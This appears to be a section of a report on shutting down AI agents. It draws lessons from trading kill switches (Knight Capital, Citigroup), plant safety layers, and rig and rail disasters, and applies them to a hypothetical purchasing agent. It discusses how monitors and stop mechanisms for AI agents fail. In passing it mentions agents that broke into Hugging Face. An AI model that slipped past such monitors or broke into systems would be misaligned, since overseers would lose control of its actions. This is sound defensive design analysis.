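The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains the error. In late July, a technician installed new software on the servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges, but missed one of the eight. That server still held code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The setting that turned on the new software on the other seven servers turned on Power Peg on this one. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled, but Knight had moved the function that counted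 the shares bought or sold in 2005 and never retested the code.

When the market opened at 9:30, the server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the market, which produced more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back.

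Knight's staff had received warnings before the market opened. From 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails that included the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a very large position build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The screen they were watching did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

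Knight had no procedure for halting the router that sent the orders, and gave its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect it. They searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In trying to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so by the break-even rule they should have disconnected the router as soon as they seriously suspected a fault.

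Knight had other controls. Three of the systems upstream of the router checked orders for errors, and one trading group had automatic shut-offs for some strategies. None of these could stop the faulty orders, because the error arose in the router, after the checks. The same could happen to the furniture maker. If a bug in its agent program submits one hinge order a thousand times, a monitor that reads the model's requests will find only one, and it will look reasonable. Only a check between the program and the marketplace, or at the marketplace, would catch the other 999.

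The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under Rule 15c3-5.

### What the exchange noticed

The New York Stock Exchange realised very early that something was wrong. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced report in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that the exchange's chief executive said it had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening. They found that trading volume on the exchange was 12% above the recent average in the first minute and 116% above it in the third. The excess peaked at 9:58, when volume was about six times the average.

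*Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (Slashdot, 2012) reposts a press account, based on unnamed people, that exchange officials called Knight at about 9:35 and several more times before deciding to shut the firm off. The SEC's order refers to Knight itself stopping the orders, so it is unclear who stopped them.

The exchange probably had the means to act sooner. The Register (2012) reported in October that kill switches already existed but that each market used them at its own discretion. The officials had reasons to hesitate, since Knight was one of the largest brokers in the country and the exchange had launched a new trading programme that morning. They may also have expected Knight to find the fault faster than they could. If they had given Knight five minutes after the first call and then cut it off, the flood of orders on their exchange would have lasted ten minutes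 instead of 45. But Knight was also sending orders to other venues, and each would have had to cut it off separately.

Automatic halts did not stop Knight either, because they responded to prices, not volume. An Industry Working Group (2012) of exchanges, brokers and investors wrote to the SEC that September that prices had not moved enough for the halts on individual stocks to prevent serious harm. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, was more positive, saying in a statement reproduced in CMS's *SEC* (2012) that the halts had stopped trading in some of the stocks and helped to limit the impact. Both accounts are plausible, since the SEC later found that 37 of the 154 stocks had moved by more than 10%, and a halt that required a move of that size would have missed the other 117. Halting one stock also doesn't stop the router from trading the others.

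### The case for several coordinated layers

The working group argued that no single safeguard removes the risk in every situation, and called for "multiple, independent, coordinated and overlapping risk checks". It mainly proposed that each exchange limit a firm's peak net notional exposure. The exchange calculates this exposure by taking the dollar difference between the firm's purchases and sales of each stock, then adding up the differences without regard to sign. A firm that has bought $600 more of one stock than it sold, and sold $400 more of another than it bought, has an exposure of $1,000. By this measure, Knight finished with an exposure of about $6.65 billion.

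The exchange would alert the firm when its exposure reached a set percentage of the limit, so the firm could investigate and raise the limit if the trading was genuine. If the firm breached the limit, the exchange would shut it out and might confidentially notify the other exchanges. The firm could return only after an authorised person there confirmed by voice that it was ready and the exchange accepted the confirmation. The group thus settled in advance who would decide on the restart, whereas the US government and Anthropic had to work this out while Fable 5 was offline.

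However, each exchange sees only its own share of the trading, so its limit can stop a firm too late or unnecessarily. If five exchanges each allowed a $1 billion position, a firm could build up $5 billion before the last one shut it out. Conversely, a firm that buys a million shares on one exchange and sells them on another ends with no position, but both exchanges would record a large one and might shut it out. Any party that sees only part of the activity can make both errors, even if its calculations are correct.

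A clearing house sees trades from every exchange. Robert Gasser, the head of the broker ITG, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2012 that a central clearing house should monitor firms' limits and be able to disconnect a broker from the whole national market. His reason, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Computerized Trading Venues* (2013), was that a clearing house's members keep capital on deposit there and may have to cover the gap if one firm loses more than it has. Because the members would pay for a failure to stop a broker, they can be relied on to stop it more than a marketplace that earns commission on every mistaken order. But if the clearing house disconnected a broker by mistake, that broker would be cut off from every exchange at once.

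### Slow adoption

By December 2012, two American exchange operators, Direct Edge and BATS, had introduced kill switches. Fox Business' *BATS rolls out free "kill switch" and other trading risk controls* described the BATS version, which members controlled and could use without charge. It cancelled all of a firm's open orders and blocked new ones, either manually or automatically. Nasdaq announced plans for a similar switch in 2014, according to Better Markets' *Nasdaq to roll out 'kill switch' to help catch trading errors*.

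Coordination took much longer. The clearing house introduced a monitoring tool in 2014 and required its members to use it, but the tool only warns them. The three largest exchange groups did not adopt a common set of controls until 2020, and these cover 12 of the 17 American stock exchanges. The controls send alerts when a firm has used 50%, 70% and 90% of its limit. At 100%, the exchange cancels the firm's open orders and rejects new ones until someone renews the limit. If the trading firm and its clearing firm set different limits, the lower one applies.

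These controls were still optional. In 2021, DTCC called for mandatory ones and made three recommendations nearly identical to those in the working group's letter nine years earlier. DTCC owns the clearing house and would benefit from stricter limits on everyone else, but its account of the delay is still informative. The parties were all in one industry under one regulator, and most of them agreed on the goal, but they took eight years to agree on even optional common controls.

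Cost may have been part of the reason. In *Written Statement of Joseph Mecane*, Mecane (2012) told the Senate on behalf of the New York Stock Exchange's owner that the industry had spent tens of millions of dollars on backstops over several years. That is far less than Knight lost, but every firm had to share the expense and only a few would ever have a disaster like Knight's.

### Objections to an automatic switch

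Participants at an SEC roundtable in October 2012 almost all supported exchange kill switches, according to The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012), but they disagreed about how a switch should work. Lou Steinberg, chief technology officer of the broker TD Ameritrade, did not want an exchange to cut his firm off automatically, which he said would "destabilize an environment that we're trying to add stability into" (BusinessTech, *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”*). He wanted people to talk first. SEC Chairman Mary Schapiro asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool would be better, according to SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*. The panellists replied that they wanted several thresholds, with a warning and time to explain before the switch was triggered.

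The Knight case is a good argument for putting a time limit on that conversation. The exchange called Knight more than once, but the people who answered couldn't find the fault. A deadline would have helped only if it was short. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $300 million in the 30 minutes that OpenAI now allows its on-call staff.

Critics cited in Markets Media's *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares* doubted that the switches would do much. They expected limits too high for anyone to reach, or switches too slow for high-speed trading. Some also thought an exchange would struggle to distinguish a runaway algorithm from one that had many orders to send.

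Firms have an incentive to set their limits too high, because a limit that is too low visibly interrupts profitable trading on the busiest days of the year, while one that is too high does no harm until a rare disaster. BATS's operating chief told Fox Business that Knight would potentially have tripped a credit limit if it had set one for its orders at the exchange. That is probably true, but Knight had left its own $2 million limit unconnected, so it was not especially likely to set a careful one at BATS.

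### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, an error at Citigroup's London broker tested many layers of control in 15 minutes. A trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed that value into the field for the number of units and created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

| What happened | Value still going ahead |
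|---|---|
| 08:56: the trader enters the basket | $444 billion |
| Two hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, stop $248 billion | $196 billion |
| The trader overrides the soft warnings and confirms the order | $196 billion |
| The trading system blocks seven orders | $189 billion |
| Four further controls suspend 242 orders, worth $163 billion, as trading proceeds | About $26 billion |
| 09:10: the trader cancels everything that remains | None, but $1.4 billion of shares already sold |

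Citigroup sold only 0.3% of the mistaken basket, which is arguably a success for layered controls, but that was still about 24 times what the trader intended to sell. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two British regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

The layers that worked were all automatic and left the trader no choice. None of the soft warnings worked. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a single pop-up window with 711 alerts, of which 65 were hard blocks. Only 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss all the soft warnings without reading them. A final window then showed the total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK", much as Anthropic's testers usually approved dangerous commands.

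In addition to its automatic controls, Citigroup had two groups of staff monitoring orders, but neither caught the error before the trader who had made it. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the error. That desk didn't act on 284 alerts. A separate risk team's system filtered out nearly all the alerts the team should have seen, though the regulators disagree about whether these were notices of large orders or of suspended ones. The risk team emailed the desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later.

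The critics of 2012 were right about the limits, at least in this case. One hard block applied to any single stock worth more than $2 billion, a threshold Citigroup later reduced to $250 million. Staff had loosened another control when markets became volatile at the start of the Covid pandemic, and nobody had since checked whether it was still effective. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on the value of a whole basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. The Prudential Regulation Authority says such a limit would have stopped the entire $444 billion.

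Citigroup also tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. An end-to-end test might have shown that a basket could pass every check on individual stocks and still be absurd as a whole. Such a test would be harder to arrange for an AI agent, because the checks belong to different firms.

The algorithm's slow pace of selling also helped as much as some of the controls, although nobody had designed it as a safeguard. The algorithm was set to spread its sales over the rest of the day, so less than 1% of the $189 billion had been sold by the time the trader cancelled. Holding the furniture maker's unusually large orders for an hour would similarly allow time to cancel them.

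### When the stop does the damage

The Prudential Regulation Authority's notice also describes a smaller incident, in May 2018, in which an exchange's limit caused a loss. A client wanted to transfer about 3.5 million shares in one company from another bank to Citigroup, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number of shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit.

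Citigroup's staff saw only the rejected purchase. They split it into two orders small enough to pass, and one of these, for two million shares, reached the exchange before the closing auction ended. With no matching sale, the purchase drove up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit had stopped a purchase and a sale that were harmless together, and the staff resubmitted only the purchase. If the furniture maker's agent were returning one batch of hinges and ordering a replacement, a stop that blocked only the return would leave the company with both batches.

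False stops can also spread through a market. American exchanges pause trading in a stock for at least five minutes when its price moves outside a band around its recent average. On 24 August 2015, prices fell steeply at the opening, and these rules set off 1,278 halts. SEC staff found that the halts affected 471 securities, an average of almost three halts each. Most of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold many stocks and trade like a single one.

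The price of such a fund normally stays close to the value of its holdings, because traders buy the fund when it is cheaper than the stocks inside it and sell those stocks. That morning, some of the stocks had not started trading or were themselves halted, so traders could not be sure what the funds were worth or offset the risk of buying them. Some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. A halt may have saved some investors from selling at a very low price, but it also kept out the traders who would have corrected that price. The number of halts doesn't show which effect was larger, because nobody can observe how the morning would have gone without them.

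Other exchanges used to be able to restart trading in a halted stock if the exchange that listed it took too long. The SEC later approved changes to this rule. Since 2017, the other exchanges have had to wait for the listing exchange to reopen the stock, although any exchange's price band can still trigger a halt.

### How far the comparison holds

Stock exchanges can set numerical limits because every order has the same few parts: a stock, a quantity, a price, and whether to buy or sell. An exchange can add up a firm's orders without knowing why the firm placed them. A marketplace or payment network could similarly cap how much the furniture maker's purchasing agent spends. There is no such total for the agent that screens job applicants, or for one that writes software and sends email. Somebody has to judge what those agents are doing, which is far more error-prone than adding up orders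 or spending.

It is also much clearer in trading who is behind an action. Each order carries the identifier of the broker responsible for it, and in Europe the firm must be able to trace the order to a particular algorithm. The marketplace knows only that someone signed in with the furniture maker's password, and often cannot tell whether it was an employee or an agent. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is partly about this problem.

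The SEC could make brokers exclusively responsible under Rule 15c3-5 because brokers register with it, hold capital and submit to inspections. A similar rule for AI agents could make the furniture maker exclusively responsible for everything done with its credentials, but the furniture maker does none of these things and may not employ anyone who could build the checks. The developer and the cloud host have the staff, but the orders don't go out under their names.

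The SEC also supervises the brokers, the exchanges and the clearing house. It brought them together within about two months of Knight's failure, and it could punish Knight for having poor controls. No single body has comparable authority over a model developer, a cloud host and a marketplace, which may also be in three different countries.

The only loss from cancelling an unmatched order is a missed trade, and even completed trades can usually be reversed at a price. Knight arranged to sell its unwanted shares to Goldman Sachs at a discount within days of its error. The furniture maker could resell surplus hinges, but no payment will undo the damage if an agent publishes confidential files or deletes the only copy of a database.

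Many agents are easier to stop than trading systems only in that they leave people more time to act. Knight's server sent thousands of orders every second, and each could become final almost at once. The furniture maker's agent places a few orders each morning, and the marketplace may take a day to ship them, so a person could read an order and call the company to cancel it. Agents that work as fast as software allows, such as those that broke into Hugging Face, don't leave this extra time.

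## Layered shutdown in industrial plants, rigs and railways

A chemical plant still holds hot, pressurised or reactive material after its pumps stop, and a freight train parked on a slope can roll away, whereas an exchange that cancels an unmatched order leaves nothing that could do harm. Engineers in these industries must therefore plan for what happens after a stop. They also place several safeguards around the same hazard, and investigators have explained in detail why some of those safeguards failed together.

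### The layers of a process plant

Chemical plants have several layers of protection, and Perez writes that each covers failures the others may miss. Suppose the pressure in a reactor begins to rise. The control system that normally keeps it steady should increase the cooling. If that doesn't work, an alarm sounds and an operator decides what to do. At a higher threshold, a safety instrumented system (sensors, a computer and shutdown valves) automatically halts the process. If the pressure still rises, a relief valve opens and lets material out before the vessel bursts. Physical barriers then contain whatever escapes.

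Engineers estimate the combined protection by multiplying the layers' failure rates. If the control system and the operator each fail one time in ten, and the automatic shutdown and the relief valve each fail one time in 100, the pressure gets past all four one time in a million. But if the operator's alarm uses the same sensor as the control system, one faulty sensor can disable both. The two then count as roughly one layer, and the combined failure rate rises to about one in 100,000.

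The international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, therefore limits what engineers may count as protection. A podcast by the consultancy Kenexis explains the main rules. Engineers may not assume that the control system reduces a risk by more than a factor of ten, and they can count it at most twice in one accident scenario. They must also show that the layers are independent and assess common causes of failure. A standby copy of the control system doesn't qualify as another layer, presumably because it runs the same software on the same readings.

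Identical sensors can also fail together. The equipment maker ABB gives the example of redundant transmitters with the same calibration error. They would all show the same wrong pressure. ABB says the traditional remedy is to use totally different systems for control and safety.

Plants have been moving away from fully separate control and safety systems. According to the 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, older safety systems typically had no connection to the control system, but integrated designs are increasingly common. A few plants run control and safety on the same computer, with separate inputs and outputs and more self-checking. Certified designs of this kind may be reliable enough, but the independence of the two functions depends on how well a single product is engineered.

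Software in the safety layer can also be attacked. Perez describes Triton, malware that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. The attackers built it to reprogram the safety controllers, and the plant discovered it only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown.

The operator's layer can fail even when every device works, because people have a reason to assume that an alarm has its usual harmless cause. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, high-pressure alarms began to sound at 2:51 one morning in November 2014. Staff blamed a long-standing problem with what they believed was mostly water in the pipes. The cause was actually liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

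### Why an abrupt stop can cause a release

If someone cuts all power to a reactor whose contents give off heat, the cooling pumps stop but the reaction continues. The temperature rises, the reaction speeds up, and the vessel may burst or vent its contents. It might be safer to stop the feed, keep cooling until the reaction dies down, and then shut off the pumps.

US federal rules assign emergency shutdowns of hazardous chemical processes to "qualified operators". When a US court halts work because of an imminent danger, its order must still allow operations to end safely and in an orderly way. A machinery standard also distinguishes between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first.

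Plants commonly design their shutdown systems so that a loss of power or signal moves the process toward its safe state. A valve that feeds in raw material should close when it loses power, while one that supplies cooling water should usually open. The furniture maker could apply the same distinction to its purchasing agent. If the agent loses contact with its monitor, its permission to buy could lapse while its ability to cancel orders stays active.

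### How many sensors must agree

The safety system itself may contain several sensors, and its designers must decide how many have to detect a danger before the system acts. This is the k-of-n choice again, but here engineers have simple formulas for both kinds of error.

Suppose a sensor's rate of dangerous undetected failures, λ, is 0.02 a year. Such a failure leaves the sensor unable to signal a danger, and nobody notices until the next test. If technicians test the sensor every T years, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 years on average, so the chance that the sensor isn't working when needed is about λT/2. With yearly tests, that is 0.01.

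If either of two sensors can trigger a shutdown, the system fails only when both sensors have failed. The probability of that is about (λt)² at time t after the last test, and it averages (λT)²/3, or 0.00013, over the test interval T. If two of three sensors must agree, the system fails when any two have failed. There are three such pairs, so the average probability is three times as high, at (λT)², or 0.0004.

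These results assume that the sensors fail independently. If 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that all the sensors share, that cause adds 5% of 0.01, or 0.0005, which is more than the figure for either redundant arrangement.

Engineers have a reason to require agreement between sensors because it reduces false trips, in which a healthy plant shuts down. Suppose each sensor gives a false signal once in 20 years and takes three days to replace. If either of two sensors can shut down the plant alone, the plant trips falsely about once in ten years. If two of three sensors must agree, it trips falsely only when a second sensor gives a false signal while the first is being replaced, which would happen about once in 8,000 years if the errors were independent. If 5% of false signals have a shared cause, the plant trips falsely about once in 380 years.

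The last column of the table adds costs to these figures, based on the illustrative assumptions that a false trip costs $500,000, a real danger arises once in ten years, and an accident costs $100 million.

| Arrangement | Fails when needed, independent errors | Fails when needed, 5% shared | False trips, 5% shared | Expected yearly cost of both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% | Once in 20 years | $125,000 |
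| Either of two | 0.013% | 0.062% | Once in 10 years | $55,000 |
| Two of three | 0.04% | 0.086% | Once in 380 years | $10,000 |

Two-of-three voting is slightly more likely to miss a danger than two sensors that can each trigger a shutdown alone, but it avoids almost all the false trips. If a false trip cost only $5,000, the two-sensor arrangement would be cheaper, at about $6,700 a year compared with about $8,600 for the three-sensor one.

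If all three sensors depend on a single shutdown valve that fails as often as one sensor, the valve adds another 0.01 to the chance that the shutdown fails and makes the sensors' redundancy almost irrelevant. Several firms that monitor an AI agent would have the same problem if they could stop it only by asking the deployer to revoke one credential.

Testing more often can improve reliability nearly as much as adding equipment. A single sensor tested every month fails when needed about 0.08% of the time, which is close to the figure for two sensors tested yearly. Testing the stop for a software agent is far cheaper than testing the stop for a refinery. For example, a company can revoke the agent's credential once a month and check that every connection closes.

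### Safeguards that people switch off

The formulas don't account for people disabling devices whose false alarms annoy them. The clearest evidence comes from Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), the crew routinely set certain gas detectors to report to a control panel without sounding an alarm, so that false alarms would not wake people.

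The crew had also bypassed a system meant to cut electrical power if a ventilation fault could let gas into an enclosed space. The chief electrician understood that the bypass had lasted five years and was normal practice across the owner's fleet. The rig still had this layer on paper, so an engineer who counted it in a calculation like the one above would have overstated the protection, and would have made the same error for every rig in the fleet.

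Anyone with several ways to stop an AI agent could make a similar mistake. If the furniture maker's staff disable an order alert because it goes off every Monday, the other firms may keep relying on it.

### Piper Alpha, 6 July 1988

Accidents involving several installations show what happens when one stops and the others continue. Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil and gas platform run by Occidental. An explosion at about 22:00 and the fires that followed killed 167 people.

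*"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) summarises the evidence given to the public inquiry under Lord Cullen. The initial explosion may have involved as little as 45 kilograms of fuel. It broke through firewalls that could resist fire but not blast, severely damaged the control room, and cut electrical power, many emergency supplies and communications. These safeguards were close enough together for one explosion to disable them all.

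The fire pumps could not start automatically because staff kept them on manual control while divers were in the water. The Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported Cullen's finding that this practice had continued despite a recommendation to change it. Even if the pumps had run, scale would have blocked many of the water-spray nozzles. Each defect hid the other, since staff starting the pumps by hand would have discovered the blocked nozzles only when the platform was already burning.

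The control room operator on Piper Alpha pressed the emergency stop before he escaped. That halted production on the platform, but the connected pipelines held about 2,000 tonnes of gas and 70,000 tonnes of oil. Sylvester-Evans notes that the emergency valve on the oil line may not have closed fully, in which case oil from the pipeline flowed back and fed the fire.

Two other platforms, Tartan and Claymore, were still pumping oil into the same export system, which helped keep up the pressure. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* reports that their crews could see the fire but did not feel empowered to shut down without instructions from shore. Texaco ran Tartan, but Occidental ran both Claymore and Piper Alpha, so the different owners can't fully explain the delay.

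The heat burst the gas line from Tartan at about 22:20. According to *Loss Prevention Bulletin 261*, a gas line operated by Total burst at about 22:50 and the one to Claymore at about 23:20. The managers on Tartan and Claymore learned of the explosion only shortly before the first rupture, so shutting down at once would probably not have prevented it, and it would not have removed the gas already in the pipes. It might have reduced the flow of oil to the fire over the next hour, but nobody can say whether that would have kept the other two gas lines from bursting.

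Linked AI agents could have the same problem. If the furniture maker halts its purchasing agent because an attacker controls it, a supplier's agent may keep filling earlier orders until someone at the supplier intervenes. The supplier's staff may see that something is wrong and still wait for the furniture maker to tell them what to do.

The disaster probably began when someone reversed the shutdown of a pump. Staff had taken the pump out of service that day and removed its safety valve for inspection. They recorded the two jobs on separate permits, which they kept in different places because the pump and the valve were on different levels. When another pump failed that night, a supervisor found the first pump's permit and signed it off for a restart. Government lawyers told the inquiry that it could reasonably find that fuel then leaked from where the valve had been.

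The supervisor had cleared one reason for the stop without knowing about the other. The same could happen if a developer and a marketplace suspend an agent for different reasons. Even if the developer finds that its model is working properly, someone may still have stolen the marketplace password.

The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned* quotes Lord Cullen as saying in 2018 that managers had rejected isolation valves on the seabed as impractical and relied on the shutdown valves and a limited water spray system. A seabed valve would have been away from the explosion and fire, and therefore more useful than another valve on the platform, even one that was more reliable in ordinary conditions.

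### Deepwater Horizon, 20 April 2010

On Deepwater Horizon, there was confusion over who could use the emergency disconnect system, which is designed to seal the well and separate the rig from it so that the rig can move away. Bud's Offshore Energy's *More on the Deepwater Horizon BOP failure* (2011) explains that the well should be sealed before the crew disconnects the pipe leading up to the rig, because the column of fluid in that pipe helps keep the well from flowing. If the well is already flowing, getting the workers away quickly becomes more important.

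The rig had two people in charge. The offshore installation manager commanded it while it was attached to a well, and the master, or captain, commanded it while it was travelling or in an emergency. The Coast Guard blamed this arrangement on a clerical error by the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered. The division between drilling and travelling was also unclear because, as the maritime news site gCaptain pointed out, a rig held in place by its own thrusters is arguably always under way.

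The installation manager, Harrell, later testified that the driller, the toolpusher (a drilling supervisor) and he himself could activate the disconnect. He then added, "I guess at times, you know, during a real emergency, even the captain", according to the transcript published by Awesome Stories. The captain told investigators he had not known he had this authority.

After the explosions, the rig's subsea supervisor came to the bridge and told the master that he was disconnecting the rig from the well. The master replied, "No, calm down. We're not EDSing." A well site leader at the panel first told the supervisor that the crew had shut in the well, but then agreed that he should press the button. The supervisor pressed it, and the panel appeared to show the correct sequence, but he concluded that the signal had never left the panel because there was no hydraulic power. About five minutes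 later, the installation manager arrived, and the master asked him for permission to disconnect. The supervisor told them he had already done it.

The Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010) reported testimony that crew members had been waiting for orders to disconnect and that the company had no written policy on handing over command. The Coast Guard concluded that the confusion may have affected the decision to disconnect. But the confusion probably caused little delay after the explosions, because the supervisor acted without permission, and the disconnect failed anyway. Bud's Offshore Energy suggests that the crew could then have tried the rig's normal release, but that would presumably have failed too if it needed the same hydraulic supply.

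Bud's Offshore Energy thinks the workers who died would likely have been safe if the rig had disconnected from the well earlier, before the first surge. The drilling crew saw abnormal pressures between about 21:00 and 21:50. During that time, the people on the drill floor had the authority to disconnect and a panel to do it from, but they did not recognise the danger early enough, and then they tried to control the well.

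The Coast Guard also found that nobody shut down the engines when gas alarms appeared on the bridge. The engines may have ignited the gas. No automatic system shut them down, and the company had not taught the bridge crew when to do it. Shutting them down immediately might have prevented or delayed the explosion in the engine area, but the engines also powered the thrusters needed to move the rig away. The crew would have had to make that trade-off within moments, without a procedure.

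In a 2006 case, a preset limit meant that a rig's manager did not have to work out how much danger justified an emergency disconnect. A presentation published by BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, describes how the rig had trouble holding its position against strong currents. The contractor's policy called for a red alert when the engines' load rose above 80%. At 08:17, one engine developed a fuel leak and went out of service. The load passed the limit, and at 08:22 the installation manager ordered the disconnect. The crew had already suspended work on the well and cut the drill pipe, so the circumstances were easier than in a sudden blowout.

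The US government responded to the Deepwater Horizon disaster with a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A district court blocked it because the government had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Perez says the Interior Department then withdrew the moratorium and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court held that this did not violate the injunction, which covered only the original measure. A party that wins a court order against one stop may therefore soon face another from the same authority. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs and that deepwater permits fell by about 71%.

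### Lac-Mégantic, 6 July 2013

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it on their own, but the train stayed in place because a running locomotive supplied pressure to its air brakes.

A fire then broke out in that locomotive. Perez explains that firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, following the railway's instructions. With no locomotive running to supply the air brakes, the pressure slowly leaked away, and just before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

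The firefighters stopped the right machine for the fire they could see, but this was dangerous because the parked train depended on that machine. The earlier stop had not secured the train to stay parked without power, and the missing hand brakes had made no visible difference while the machine was running.

An AI agent can also keep something safe by continuing to run. Suppose the furniture maker has a standing weekly order for hinges, and the agent cancels that week's delivery whenever stocks are high. If the cloud host shuts down the agent, the deliveries resume even when stocks are high, though the host sees only a successful shutdown.

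After the accident, Canadian and American regulators issued rules about securing stopped trains. The Canadian directive required railways to keep unauthorised people out of the cabs of unattended locomotives. It also banned railways from leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track while it was attached to tank cars loaded with dangerous goods. These measures cover how a train is left, rather than who may stop it. The equivalent for an agent would be a list of everything that depends on it, which its deployer could give to anyone able to shut it down.

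### Recommending a stop and ordering one

The worker who notices a danger often has no authority to shut down the plant. US federal law gives control of an emergency shutdown to qualified operators. Other employees have a right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. The Supreme Court recognised this right in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). A refusal protects the worker, but the plant may keep running.

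California went further after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Since October 2017, its rule for petroleum refineries has required employers to let any employee recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard. Employers must also give the authority to order a shutdown to the qualified operator in charge of the unit, who knows how to shut it down safely.

Whether it is safer to have workers recommend a shutdown to operators or to let everyone order one depends on how people behave. Suppose 90% of workers who see a hazard would recommend a shutdown, and operators accept 80% of justified recommendations. The plant then stops in 72% of cases. Letting workers order the shutdown themselves would do worse if only half of them would dare to halt a refinery on their own authority, and better if nearly all of them would act and knew the correct shutdown sequence.

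Many industrial companies go beyond the legal minimum by promising stop-work authority, which lets any worker halt a job that looks unsafe. The accidents above give mixed evidence about how such a promise would work in practice. The crews of Tartan and Claymore waited for instructions while they watched another platform burn. The supervisor on Deepwater Horizon pressed the button after his captain had told him not to. Accident reports, like the AI Incident Database, mostly leave out the stops that worked.

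Government inspectors also have unequal powers. An American workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor must ask a court for an order. The federal environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when there is no time to sue. European countries must prohibit the use of a plant whose safety measures are seriously deficient. Of these, the workplace inspector is probably most like a researcher who discovers a dangerous AI agent and has to persuade someone else to halt it.

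### Alarms that call the driver

Railways face a further problem, because a stopped train becomes an obstacle for the next one. In 1898, the rules of London's Metropolitan Railway required a guard whose train had stopped on the line to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first. He placed small explosive charges on the rail as he went. An approaching driver who set one off had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, the driver had to assume there was danger.

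Modern crews can instead clip a wire across the rails. The signalling system then registers the section as occupied and turns the signals behind the train to danger. Both methods warn the trains that need it, whereas a developer that halts an AI agent often cannot tell which other systems were waiting for its output.

Passengers on modern trains usually can't stop the train between stations. If someone pulls the alarm at a platform, the brakes apply. If the train has left, the alarm alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform. This is safer in a fire, because passengers can get off there more easily than in a tunnel. On an escalator, by contrast, anyone can stop it immediately by pressing a button.

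The arrangement depends on the driver responding visibly to passengers. In 2013, an electrical fault filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm but "perceived little or no response", according to the accident investigators whom Perez cites. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track. At Clapham Common in 2023, passengers activated the alarms while the doors stayed closed, and about 100 of an estimated 500 left the train by themselves.

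People who receive no answer may therefore take a more dangerous step. A marketplace that warns the furniture maker about its agent and hears nothing might suspend the company's whole account, including orders its staff placed by hand. The marketplace might be more willing to wait if it immediately received a reply saying that someone is checking and when to expect the next update. The reply would have to be honest, because a standard message that nobody follows up would only delay the suspension.

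Railways also have some of the best figures on deliberate false alarms. The British train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Misuse has been punishable by a fine for almost as long as the alarm has existed, but it still happens. An online alarm for reporting AI agents would probably attract more abuse, since one person could send thousands of reports remotely. False reports would do less damage if the alarm triggered a review rather than a stop.

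### Where an agent differs from a plant

The reliability formulas assume that equipment fails at random and at a steady rate, but software doesn't wear out. A flaw in the program that revokes an agent's credentials is usually there from the start and in every copy, so the share of failures with a common cause could approach 100%. Tests are still useful because a new connection or a changed permission can break a stop that worked last month.

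The plant rules on independence are easier to apply. A company could count two safeguards as one if both run on the developer's model or both read the same agent program's logs. It could also limit how much protection it assumes from the model's own training, as IEC 61511 does for the control system. These would be conservative assumptions rather than measurements, and nobody knows whether the standard's factor of ten would be too generous or too strict for an AI model.

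Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might lose control because its equipment and chemicals are known in advance. No comparable list exists for an agent that can browse the web and write its own programs. A shutdown system that covers a fixed set of purchases might work well for the furniture maker's hinge orders but miss a danger that arises when an employee asks the same agent to negotiate a contract.

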